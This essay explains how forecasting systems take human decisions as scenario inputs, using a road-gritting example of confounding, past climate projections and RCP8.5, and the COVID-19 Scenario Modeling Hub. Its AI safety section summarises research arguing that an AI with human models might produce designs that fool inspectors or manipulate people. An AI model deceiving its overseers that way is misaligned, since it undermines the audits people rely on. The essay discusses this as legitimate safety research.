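# Treating human decisions as scenario inputs instead of predicting them

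## Forecasts that take human decisions as given

Some forecasting systems let the user specify a human decision and then predict what would follow from it. Climate scientists work this way when they run a model on an assumed emissions pathway, as do city engineers when they compute how traffic would change if a bridge closed. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, find the practice in fisheries management, economics, energy, military planning and epidemiology, and note that these fields have no common vocabulary for it. A scenario input is a future human decision, or its direct result, that the user supplies and the system does not predict. Examples include the tonnage of carbon dioxide emitted and the share of a population that accepts a vaccine.

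Some AI safety researchers would like capable predictors that contain little information about people. A system that receives human decisions from its user may need less of this information, depending on what exactly the user supplies and how the system arrived at its answers.

### Projections and forecasts

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, including uncertainty about human decisions, while a projection is a statement of what would happen under a given scenario. Runge and colleagues define the terms in nearly the same way, and add that a good projection gives probabilities for the outcomes but usually none for the scenario itself. Climate science follows the same convention. *Climate projection*, a glossary entry from the European Commission's JRC, distinguishes projections from predictions because projections depend on an emissions scenario, which rests on assumptions "that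 may or may not be realized".

One line of probability connects the two:

p(y) = Σ p(y|s) p(s)

Here y is an outcome, s runs over the scenarios, p(y|s) is the projection for scenario s, and p(s) is the probability that people will act as s describes. A forecaster has to estimate both factors, while someone who issues projections estimates only p(y|s) and leaves p(s) to the user, who may set one scenario's probability to 1 or compare several scenarios without weighting them. Runge and colleagues point out that projections can be combined into a proper forecast if the scenarios cover the important uncertainties and each has a weight. Somebody has to provide those weights, so a reader cannot tell from the projections alone how an epidemic will go.

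Leaving p(s) out also makes projections hard to score. Suppose a model projects 500 hospital admissions on the assumption that half the population accepts a vaccine. In the event 70% accept it, and 400 people go to hospital. The miss is 100, but it has two parts, which Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, separate like this:

miss = (projection − what the assumed scenario would really have brought) + (what the assumed scenario would really have brought − what happened)

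The first bracket measures conditional accuracy, which is how close a projection comes to reality when its scenario matches what people did. The second bracket is the scenario error, the part of the miss caused by assuming decisions that people did not take. If 50% uptake would have led to 650 admissions, the model's projection was 150 too low and the scenario error was 250 in the other direction. The visible miss is only 100 because the two errors partly cancel.

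Howerton and Lessler argue that the model's own error matters most for decisions, because decision-makers choose by comparing the scenarios that the modellers ran. Measuring that error requires the figure of 650, which nobody ever observes. One option is to score only the projections whose scenarios came close to events, but this discards most of them. Modellers can also rerun the model with the decisions people actually took and study how its errors vary across places such as the American states. A third option is to estimate the missing outcome statistically from places that did behave as the scenario assumed. Any figure for conditional accuracy still involves some extrapolation, because two models can agree at the scenario that came true and differ widely at the scenarios the user cared about.

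### Decisions the user controls, and everyone else's

A user-controlled decision is one that the person asking can make, and can therefore supply as an input. A council that wants to know what gritting the roads tonight would achieve needs the probability of the outcome given each option, p(y|s), but doesn't need to estimate how likely it is to choose that option, p(s). The philosopher Isaac Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that probabilities for one's own options play no useful role in deliberating about them. Alan Hájek disagrees in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), which rebuts many of the arguments for Levi's side and proposes theoretical uses for such probabilities. The council can compare its options without settling this dispute, which is about what a rational deliberator may believe.

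Third-party behaviour is what people other than the user do, including how they react to the user's decision. What counts as third-party behaviour therefore depends on who the user is. In an example from Runge and colleagues, a vaccination recommendation is a decision for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention but an uncertainty for a hospital. Even for the agency, vaccine coverage is partly a decision and partly an uncertainty, because the agency controls its information campaigns but not how individuals respond to them. A hospital manager who enters a national vaccination rate is guessing what other people will do, although the software treats the number the same way it would treat a choice.

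p(y|s) also depends on third parties' decisions, because a scenario input fixes only one decision and everyone else's must still be predicted. For example, a projection of what school closures would do to an epidemic requires some assumption about where the children go instead. According to *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026), models that adjust a forecast to a new intervention make such assumptions implicitly, and the assumptions are often unstated or impossible to determine from the data.

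### Conditioning and intervening

The expression p(y|s) can mean conditioning on a decision or intervening on it, and the two readings can lead to opposite recommendations. Conditioning means predicting the outcome among cases in which the decision was observed, so the decision also serves as evidence about its causes. It is no longer evidence about its usual causes under intervention, which means predicting the outcome if the decision were set from outside.

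An invented council shows the difference. Twenty per cent of nights are icy. The council grits its roads on 90% of icy nights and on 10% of the others. Accidents average 10 on an icy night without grit, 6 on an icy night with grit, and 2 on any other night. Over 1,000 nights the records look like this:

| Kind of night | Nights | Accidents per night | Total accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy, gritted | 180 | 6 | 1,080 |
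| Icy, not gritted | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Not icy, gritted | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Not icy, not gritted | 720 | 2 | 1,440 |

Conditioning takes the average within each group of nights. The 260 gritted nights had 1,240 accidents, about 4.8 a night. The 740 nights without grit had 1,640, about 2.2 a night. Ice causes accidents and also leads the council to grit, so grit looks dangerous in these averages. A circumstance that influences both the decision and the outcome is called a confounder.

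Intervening keeps the weather at its usual frequencies whatever the council does:

with grit: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8

without grit: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

Gritting prevents 0.8 accidents a night. A council that treated the conditional figures as advice would stop gritting, and its average would rise from 2.88 accidents a night to 3.6.

Some people still need the conditional figures. A resident who sees the gritting lorry go by, and has no thermometer, should expect 4.8 accidents that night. The scenario sum needs the conditional figures too, because weighting 4.8 and 2.2 by the 26% of nights with grit and the 74% without gives the true average of 2.88. The same sum with the intervening figures gives 3.4, which is what the average would be if the council gritted 26% of nights at random. The forecaster and the decision-maker therefore need different quantities under the same symbol. Causal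 theorists avoid the ambiguity by writing p(y|do(s)) for an intervention. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) works through the standard illustration, in which a running sprinkler is evidence that the season is dry, but the person who has just turned it on cannot infer this.

### How the council's habits get into the predictor

The conditional figure of 4.8 depends on how many gritted nights are icy, and Bayes' rule gives that share:

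p(ice|grit) = p(grit|ice) p(ice) / p(grit) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The factor p(grit|ice), here 0.9, is the council's decision rule. A predictor trained on a log of gritting and accidents, without temperatures, can reach 4.8 only by absorbing the effect of that factor. It then contains an implicit behaviour model, meaning information about how people decide that it acquired without being trained to predict decisions. Anyone who knows how often the roads freeze and how many accidents happen on each kind of night can calculate the council's 90% and 10% from the unrounded versions of 4.8 and 2.2.

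If a new manager starts gritting on half of the mild nights, the average for gritted nights falls from 4.8 to 3.2, even though the salt, the roads and the weather have not changed. The old predictor is now wrong, but the intervening figure is still 2.8. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, warn of this failure in the risk scores that courts, hospitals and welfare offices use. Developers commonly train these scores on pooled past cases without modelling the decisions officials made, and the scores become unreliable when those decisions change.

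Intervening removes the decision rule from the calculation. Galles and Pearl write the probability of a whole situation as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. For the council, the product is p(ice) × p(grit|ice) × p(accidents|ice, grit). Setting a variable from outside amounts to dividing by its factor, here p(grit|ice), which leaves the factors that describe weather and roads.

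The same mistake can make a model completely certain about something unknown. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results. Given that the expert opened box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize. If someone with no idea where the prize is picks box 1 and enters that choice as though it were the expert's, the model again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that prompting a language model is also conditioning of this kind.

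Ortega and colleagues note that control engineers avoid this problem because they treat an action as an index that selects one distribution from a family, not as a random variable with its own probability. A simulator built from the physics of salt and ice would work the same way. It would take grit as an input and contain no p(grit|ice) that could affect the forecast. The problem can arise in predictors that learn from records of human decisions.

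Even such a predictor can avoid this problem if the decision depended only on things the predictor also receives, plus chance. For example, a predictor that receives the road temperature can learn 6, 10 and 2 separately, and the council's rule then makes no difference. In *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), an autopilot that steers from the same camera as the model, with some random variation added, meets this condition, but a skipper who feels the current and steers against it does not. Leaving out inputs to save computing power can also break the condition. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model of only part of what an agent observes can lead to wrong plans, because the omitted part acts as a confounder.

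When people act on information that the data leaves out, more data of the same kind will not show what their actions cause. A proof in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) uses a demonstrator who sees a hidden coin and always chooses the action that matches it. In one world the outcome follows the action, and in another it follows the coin. Both worlds produce the same records, but if an outsider sets the action to 1, the outcome is 1 every time in the first world and half the time in the second. *Counterfactual World Models* makes a similar practical point that logged data can reveal which actions nobody tried but cannot confirm that the person acting had no extra information.

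Predicting the results of untried actions is a separate difficulty. If the council gritted on every icy night, the records would contain no icy night without grit, and the figure of 10 could not be learned from them. *AnyGoal* (2026) says that a predictor trained on such records may stop depending on the stated action and return whatever usually followed. A user who enters "icy, no grit" would then get 6, the result for a gritted road, because the prediction still assumes the council's normal decision.

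Liu and colleagues set out the standard assumptions under which records support an intervening answer. The measured circumstances must account for any link between the decision and the outcomes each option would lead to, every option must have had some chance of being chosen in every kind of case, and one case's decision must not affect another's outcome. A council that decided by coin toss each evening for a winter would meet the first two assumptions by design, and its conditional and intervening figures would agree. Few councils will do that on icy nights, and such an experiment is not feasible for many of the decisions people most want to ask about.

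### The AI safety motive

In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the case for predictors with little information about people. They use "human models" to mean whatever an AI system learns about human preferences, approval or thinking, and they urge more research on safe designs that don't use such models.

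Their main argument is that modelling humans makes audits less reliable. Suppose an advanced AI system designs a mass transit network, and people inspect the design before they build it. If the system contains a good model of what people approve of, the inspectors' approval is weaker evidence that the design is good, because the search may have found something that merely appeals to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who learns from past exam papers, whose score is weaker evidence of knowing the subject than the score of a student who studied the material. They concede that some pressure towards misleading designs remains without human models, since engineers who keep rejecting bad-looking designs will end up favouring the ones that fool them. They think this pressure is weaker because it comes from engineers selecting between versions of the system, not from the system's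 own search.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that the first very capable system may not match its specification, and they would prefer the faulty version to contain nothing that helps it exploit people's mistakes. In their view, a small design change could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. They also suggest that a detailed enough model of a person could itself suffer, and that predicting goal-directed people could produce goal-directed parts inside the system, though they consider the added risk from such parts small.

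Scenario inputs seem a natural way to achieve this, since a system that is given the decision has one less reason to model the person making it. The gritting example shows that training data can reintroduce that reason, but not that what the system then learns is dangerous. Learning a 90% gritting rate is far from gaining the psychological insight that would help a system deceive its inspectors. How much more a predictor would learn from richer records is an empirical question.

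Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several difficulties with avoiding models of people. A transit network is for people, so its designers can hardly specify the task without referring to them, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them. Critics argue more strongly that avoiding such models hurts performance. Every piece of information about what people want narrows what a system might do, so the most useful system will have the most such information. That system has a model of people whether or not its designers call it one. Developers who avoid these models would then fall behind those who use them, unless all developers agreed to avoid them.

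A different objection is that withholding information about people makes an AI system harder to oversee. One way to keep a system safe is to have people judge its reasoning as well as its results, but those judgements carry a great deal of information about the judges, so a developer who withholds that information loses this check. The proposal is most plausible for science and engineering, because tasks such as predicting a protein's shape require very little knowledge of people, whereas marketing depends almost entirely on it.

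More recently, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have sought safety through training instead of by limiting what a predictor models about people. Their predictor would model planning and deception in others, but its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes the aim as a model of everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior". If that works, there is no safety reason to exclude human decisions from its predictions. But the argument holds only under stated assumptions about training, and it excludes deliberate misuse, where a detailed model of people would be as useful to a manipulator as Kumar and Garrabrant fear.

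Developers have meanwhile become better at keeping specific knowledge out of models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls curating training data an effective way to limit knowledge of cyber and biological attacks, though the experiments are expensive and error-prone. Knowledge of human decision-making is probably harder to keep out. A filter can look for documents that contain instructions for making a pathogen, but the council's rule was implicit in a list of accidents.

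### Three questions for any such system

Conditional accuracy only partly measures how accurate and useful a forecast remains when the user supplies the decision. A projection can be excellent for a scenario that nobody will choose or that the user cannot bring about.

In the gritting example, the system still implicitly predicts how drivers behave. Drivers never appeared as a variable, but the figure of 6 accidents on a gritted icy night already includes the effect of however much faster they drive when they see salt on the road.

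The model may also have learned the decision-maker's habits. In a simulator built from physical equations, any such habits would be in the numbers that its builders fitted to past data. For a trained predictor, the most direct test is to try it on a place or period in which people decided by a different rule and see whether the errors grow.

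## Climate projections conditioned on emissions pathways

Climate scientists have published projections of global warming since 1970, so the older ones can now be checked against decades of temperature records. The scenario input is a pathway of emissions, or of the greenhouse gas concentrations that result from them. Nobody controls this input alone, because it results from the combined decisions of governments, companies and households worldwide.

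### From storyline to temperature

A modern climate projection starts with a storyline about society, usually one of five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which describe how population, economic growth, technology and international cooperation might develop. An integrated assessment model, which simulates the economy, energy use and land use together, turns the storyline into yearly emissions. A climate model uses those emissions to calculate temperature, rainfall and other physical variables. Other researchers then use the results to estimate damage to harvests, coasts or health.

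The integrated assessment model simulates human behaviour, such as the amount of coal that power stations burn as solar panels get cheaper. The climate model receives only the resulting emissions and land use. Gavin Schmidt (2026) points out in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* that the climate model's output depends on the emissions and not on how well the economic blocs behind them cooperate. Very different societies can produce similar emissions, as van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* for a storyline of rival, inward-looking regions and one of rapid fossil-fuelled growth.

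Until recently, modellers gave climate models a fixed series of carbon dioxide concentrations, which depend on how much carbon the oceans and forests absorb as well as on how much people emit. For the current round of experiments, Van Vuuren and colleagues ask most modelling groups to start from carbon dioxide emissions and let their models calculate the concentrations. The input is now closer to what people decide, and the projections include the uncertainty about how much carbon the oceans and forests will absorb, which the old method left out.

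A physical climate model is unlikely to contain an implicit model of human behaviour. Modellers do adjust some parameters to reproduce the past climate, so a good fit to the past may not be an independent test, as Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) caution in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. But those parameters represent physical processes that the model cannot simulate in detail. Past emissions are known inputs, so the fitting does not require explaining why people emitted what they did. Machine-learned climate models learn their physics from data, so they need a separate check.

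### Seventeen old projections

Hausfather and colleagues compared old models only with what happened after their publication, to make the test independent. They collected 17 projections, the earliest from 1970 and the latest from the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They checked each against five temperature records up to 2017 or the year the projection ended. Ten of the 17 matched the observed warming over time, four were too warm, and three were too cool.

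That comparison mixes errors in the physics with errors in the scenarios. Climate scientists express the combined effect of greenhouse gases and other influences as radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre (W/m²). In eight of the 17 projections, the assumed forcing grew significantly faster or slower than the best estimates of actual forcing.

Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming went with each unit of forcing. They expressed this as an implied transient climate response (TCR), roughly the warming to expect by the time a gradual rise has doubled the carbon dioxide in the air:

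implied TCR = F2x × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing, and F2x is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 W/m². They estimated ΔT/ΔF by regression and left out volcanoes and the sun because sudden changes in either would distort the estimate.

Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing increase of 1.8 W/m². Its implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.9 / 1.8 = 1.85°C. Suppose people then emitted less than the model assumed, so forcing rose by only 1.2 W/m² and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The observed TCR is 3.7 × 0.6 / 1.2, which is also 1.85°C. The projection was 50% too warm, but the model had the right relationship between forcing and temperature.

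The measure also gives an estimate of the warming that the assumed forcing would have caused, which Howerton and Lessler's split requires but nobody could observe. If warming is proportional to forcing, the assumed 1.8 W/m² would have caused 0.6 × 1.8 / 1.2 = 0.9°C. The model projected the same warming, so its own error is zero and the whole 0.3°C miss is scenario error.

On implied TCR, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. Five that had failed on temperature now passed, and one that had passed now failed. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and a score below 0 is worse than assuming no change at all. Some of the scores moved a long way:

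| Projection | Skill on temperature over time | Skill on implied TCR |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average score did not change. Removing the forcing errors raised the scores of models with good physics and a poor scenario, and lowered the scores of models whose forcing errors had offset other errors. The rise from 10 matches to 14 should be interpreted with some care, because a projection counts as a match whenever the 95% interval for its difference from observations includes zero, and uncertainty about past forcing widens that interval. Manabe's projection counts as a match on implied TCR, although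 its skill could lie anywhere between −0.11 and 0.94.

Four projections from the 1970s got temperatures about right because two errors largely cancelled. In these models, the atmosphere adjusted to new forcing at once, with no allowance for the heat that the oceans absorb, so they warmed too much per unit of forcing. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. Of the four, only Mitchell's failed the implied TCR test outright. Because leaving out the other influences was the modellers' own simplification, the implied TCR measure removes more than wrong guesses about human decisions.

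Rasool and Schneider's model, which warmed too little on both measures, had a fault in its physics. *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (Gavin Schmidt, 2019) explains that the model omitted an adjustment in the stratosphere and some of water vapour's absorption of sunlight. Schneider had noted the problem by 1975.

### Hansen's three scenarios

The best-known projections in the set come from a 1988 paper by James Hansen and co-authors at NASA, which featured in testimony to the US Congress that year. Hansen's team ran one model on three scenarios. Emissions grew fast in Scenario A, grew more slowly in Scenario B, which the team thought the most plausible, and were cut drastically in Scenario C.

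Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of the real increase, particularly because of methane and halocarbons, industrial gases that governments later restricted under the Montreal Protocol. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model still warmed roughly a fifth too much per unit of forcing. Hausfather and colleagues count this as a match because it falls within the uncertainty. Part of the excess may also arise because the models report air temperature everywhere, while the records use water temperature at sea, which lowers the recorded trend by about 7%.

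In a comment below Schmidt's article, the policy researcher Roger Pielke said the study confirmed that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He also thought it pointless to fault Hansen for failing to predict energy use and policy. Scenario B was clearly too warm as a forecast but much more accurate as a conditional projection, although its central estimate was still somewhat high.

The implied TCR for Scenario C was far too high, even though the same model passed on Scenarios A and B. The error comes from the measure. Forcing in Scenario C stays roughly constant after 2000, but temperatures keep rising because the oceans take decades to warm in response. Dividing this continued warming by almost no further forcing inflates the ratio. The formula works only when forcing changes slowly and fairly steadily.

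This limit matters because Scenario C is the one in which people act decisively. In five of the seven scenarios climate modellers are now running, carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero or below by 2100. Past projections have a good record, but they were tested while forcing kept rising, so that record gives less direct support to projections of what happens once emissions stop.

### The scenarios of 2026

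Van Vuuren and colleagues designed those seven scenarios for the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so that others can compare the results. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the final emissions through a simple climate model to get an early estimate of the warming. The last column shows the middle estimate, with the 5–95% range in brackets.

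| Scenario | What people do | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Roll back, then cut to net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Keep the policies of 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Keep them until 2040, then cut | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Cut enough to stay below 2°C, probably | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
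| Low-to-Negative | Cut later, then remove CO₂ on a large scale | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Cut as fast as seems plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

Projections remain very uncertain even when the human decisions are specified. The temperature range for the Medium scenario is 1.7°C wide, as wide as the gap between the middle estimates for the High and Very Low scenarios. This uncertainty is about how sensitive the climate is to forcing and how much carbon the land and oceans will keep absorbing.

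Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios, and argue that published attempts to calculate them depend on subjective judgements that few researchers share. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its chance of happening is not negligible. They expect High and Very Low to be less likely than the scenarios between them, because they placed both at the edge of what seemed plausible. They warn against treating Medium as the most likely future, since governments may strengthen or weaken their policies.

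Their judgement of plausibility also assumes that climate change harms nobody. The integrated assessment models leave out its effects on farming, energy use and economic growth, partly because other researchers will use the projections to estimate those effects and would otherwise count them twice, and partly because the models lack the detail to represent them properly. The assumption matters most for the High scenario, in which warming exceeds 3°C without affecting the economy or politics.

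In two of the storylines, High-to-Low and Medium-to-Low, governments may tighten their policies partly because they have seen the damage. But scenario designers decide when this happens, and no model calculates it from the warming. This does not affect the physical projection, since 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by the same amount whatever people thought about it. Whether people would ever emit that much while watching the consequences remains unknown.

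The new range no longer includes SSP5-8.5, the highest scenario of the previous round. Its emissions reached about 126 billion tonnes a year in 2100, compared with 55 billion in High, and it leads to 4.7°C of warming in Hausfather's simple model. Van Vuuren and colleagues now call such emissions implausible because of falling renewable energy costs, new climate policies and recent emission trends. The announcement revived a long dispute about SSP5-8.5 and its predecessor, RCP8.5.

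### RCP8.5 and its readers

RCP8.5 was the highest of four Representative Concentration Pathways that scientists published in 2011, and it is named for the radiative forcing it reaches in 2100. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple over the century and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), place it at about the 90th percentile of the no-climate-policy scenarios available at the time. Many researchers nevertheless described it as "business as usual". Hausfather has called criticism of that description reasonable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

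*How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (Pielke 2026) explains how RCP8.5 came to be used as a baseline without anyone acting in bad faith. The RCP designers reversed the usual order by choosing the forcing levels first, so that climate modellers could start their slow computer runs, and only later looking for societies that could produce those levels. Of the four pathways, only RCP8.5 was built as a world without climate policy, so researchers who wanted a no-policy baseline from the set had to use it.

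The four pathways also came from four integrated assessment models with different assumptions about population and technology. The designers warned that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other three, but the 2018 US National Climate Assessment used it that way and treated RCP4.5 as the result of successful policy. The difference between the two then appears to be the benefit of climate policy, although part of it comes from comparing different models. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) show in *Factcheck* that actual emissions over the past decade have run close to RCP4.5.

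People outside climate research made similar mistakes. Schmidt writes that banks and consultants treated the projections as predictions, and that people planning for climate change often assumed a particular pathway was the most likely one. In effect, they set p(s) to 1 for a scenario that had not been assigned a probability. Donald Trump made the opposite error in May 2026 when he declared the RCP8.5 projections wrong. Those projections describe the warming expected if emissions follow the scenario, so lower actual emissions do not refute them.

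Climate modellers still have good uses for extreme scenarios, as Pielke accepts. Strong forcing makes the climate's response easier to distinguish from natural variation. Researchers studying a world 4°C warmer also needed runs that got that hot, and in the previous round only SSP5-8.5 produced enough of them. Greenland melted more slowly in ice sheet models than in observations, even under RCP8.5, so Schmidt suggests that too much forcing might bring the models closer to the likely outcome. This use is less reassuring because the errors would cancel, as they did in the 1970s, but a user could not know by how much.

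Hausfather, Peters and Forster conclude that RCP8.5 was never likely and that the world has still made real progress. They estimate that progress at about 0.7°C by comparing the Medium scenario, at 2.8°C in the provisional version they used, with the average of the published no-policy scenarios, at about 3.5°C. They reject the 1.7°C figure that comes from measuring against RCP8.5 as an exaggeration. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke argues that the scenario was implausible from the day it appeared, comparing it to projecting that a boy who grew a foot between 12 and 16 would be nine feet tall at 28. He concludes that climate policy deserves no credit for avoiding the scenario.

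One of Pielke's objections is that RCP8.5 needed five times the world's proven coal reserves, and that High repeats the mistake on a smaller scale. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that fossil fuel use in High exceeds known reserves, but reply that it is well below total resources, which include deposits not yet profitable to extract. Reserves can grow with prices and technology, so exceeding them does not make a scenario impossible. RCP8.5 was harder to defend because it also needed coal to be converted into liquid fuel on a large scale and solar power to improve more slowly.

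The other part is about why solar power became cheap. Pielke sees the fall in price as the continuation of a fifty-year trend that the scenario should have included. Hausfather, Peters and Forster credit subsidies in Germany and Japan and later investment by China, which would make the fall partly a result of policy. Modellers in 2011 could see the trend whatever its cause, which supports Pielke's criticism of the scenario. But the trend doesn't show that prices would have kept falling without government support, so policy may still have made a difference.

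The estimate of 0.7°C is also uncertain, as Hausfather, Peters and Forster say, because nobody can observe what would have happened without those policies. An average of published scenarios depends on which ones researchers chose to write, and Pielke objects that a collection of scenarios is not a probability distribution. Estimates from before the 2015 Paris Agreement give some independent support. The International Energy Agency expected 3.5°C, and the monitoring group Climate Action Tracker expected 3.6°C.

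The dispute is almost entirely about p(s). Neither side argues that climate models miscalculated the warming that RCP8.5 emissions would cause.

### Whether to attach probabilities

*Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) argues that scenario authors might do better to provide probabilities, because users will otherwise guess their own and some will guess badly. The designer of a sea wall, for example, needs to know how high the water might rise in a rare bad case, which depends heavily on the chance of very high emissions. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider similarly argued that telling policymakers a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless unless they also hear how likely that is.

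The usual objection to assigning probabilities to scenarios is that nobody knows enough about technology and politics in 2100 to make them meaningful, and that they may distract people from the full range of possibilities. Some researchers have compromised by treating all scenarios as equally likely, but the result then depends on how many scenarios of each kind the set includes. Equal weights on the seven CMIP7 scenarios would give an average warming of about 2.3°C, well below the 2.9°C for current policies, largely because three of the seven are low.

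Ho and colleagues tested whether experts think of scenarios as equally likely. They showed researchers pairs of emission ranges for 2100, asked how much more likely one was than the other, and used the answers to estimate each person's probability distribution. Of 66 experts who considered a future with little climate policy, only three had a middle estimate within the range of SSP5, the fossil-fuelled storyline, and none had a middle estimate above it. Some of those invited refused to take part because they objected to assigning probabilities.

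These judgements now look too high. In the three groups of experts, surveyed in 2016 and 2017, the typical middle estimate for 2100 was between 54 and 71 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The High scenario of 2026, which its designers made as high as they thought plausible, reaches 55, so within ten years the middle of the experts' range had become roughly the upper limit. Results also differed by method at the time. A set of six integrated assessment models gave a median of 87 billion tonnes, while the experts' median was 58. Anyone who publishes probabilities would need to revise them often. Schmidt and Pielke disagree on most of the other questions here, but both want the scenarios themselves updated more often.

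A city planning a sea wall doesn't control global emissions, so it has to judge how likely the High and Low pathways are. Governments negotiating a climate treaty jointly control some of those emissions, so they mainly need to compare what different agreements would achieve, although each still has to guess what the others will do.

Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, suggests that users who need a baseline take the range between the Medium-to-Low and Medium scenarios, or about 2.3°C to 3°C of warming. Researchers at the EDHEC Climate Institute reached a median of about 2.7°C using published estimates of the economic damage from carbon dioxide. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* compares emissions from several integrated assessment models with those behind the standard scenarios. It finds that SSP5-8.5 is unlikely in the second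 half of the century, but that there is no agreement on which scenario is most likely. On this evidence, a city should not treat SSP5-8.5 as the expected case, but it still has to choose its own weights for the lower-emissions scenarios.

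## Epidemic projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Modellers can check an epidemic projection within months and a climate projection only after decades, but epidemic scenarios also go out of date much faster. One of the largest sets of epidemic projections comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a collaboration of academic and government researchers that began in December 2020. Its teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths three to twelve months ahead. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) compared the projections with what happened. Many of these researchers had also built the models or run the Hub.

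An epidemic spreads differently once people become careful, whereas rain falls whether or not everyone opens an umbrella, as the epidemiologist Alessandro Vespignani told Northeastern University (2025). A modeller given the vaccination rate as an input therefore still has to predict how much people will mix.

### How a round worked

The Hub's coordinators first asked health officials which questions mattered most. In every round after the first, they picked two uncertainties or interventions, called axes, and set two levels for each, which gave four scenarios. A round might look like this:

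| | Variant spreads less easily | Variant spreads more easily |
|---|---|---|
| 80% vaccinated | Scenario A | Scenario B |
| 70% vaccinated | Scenario C | Scenario D |

Between four and nine teams then ran their own models on all four scenarios. Most used compartmental models, which divide the population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculate how many people move between the groups over time. For each week and state, a team submitted 23 points of a probability distribution, from a number it thought had a 99% chance of being exceeded to one it thought had a 1% chance.

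The coordinators combined the teams' answers with a linear opinion pool, which averages probabilities. If one model gives a 90% chance that admissions will stay below 10,000 and another gives 30%, the pool gives 60%. When one model projects about 5,000 admissions and another about 15,000, the pooled range covers both, whereas averaging them would give 10,000, which neither model projected. From Round 4 on, the coordinators also dropped the highest and lowest probabilities at each point before averaging.

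The hub took five weeks on average to turn a set of scenarios into published projections. The Omicron variant arrived during the wait for Round 10's projections, and the coordinators cancelled their release because the round's assumptions were already wrong.

### Who controls the inputs

The Hub's scenario inputs were of three kinds:

| Kind of input | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Official decisions | Authorising vaccines for children, approving new boosters, keeping restrictions | Federal agencies and state governments |
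| Mass behaviour | Vaccine uptake, compliance with restrictions | Millions of individuals |
| Biology | How easily a variant spreads, how severe it is, how fast immunity fades | Nobody |

The main users were federal and state health agencies, so users controlled only the decisions in the first row, and no single agency controlled all of those. The scenarios also tended to combine the rows. For example, Round 9 was about authorising vaccines for children, but its scenarios specified how many children would be vaccinated each week, which depended on their parents.

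Officials have even less direct control over some scenario inputs. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025), a guide for health departments, builds alternative scenarios for Michigan by raising or lowering the transmission rate by 25%. That rate depends on official rules, people's caution and the virus, so a department that wants the lower-transmission scenario still has to work out how to bring it about.

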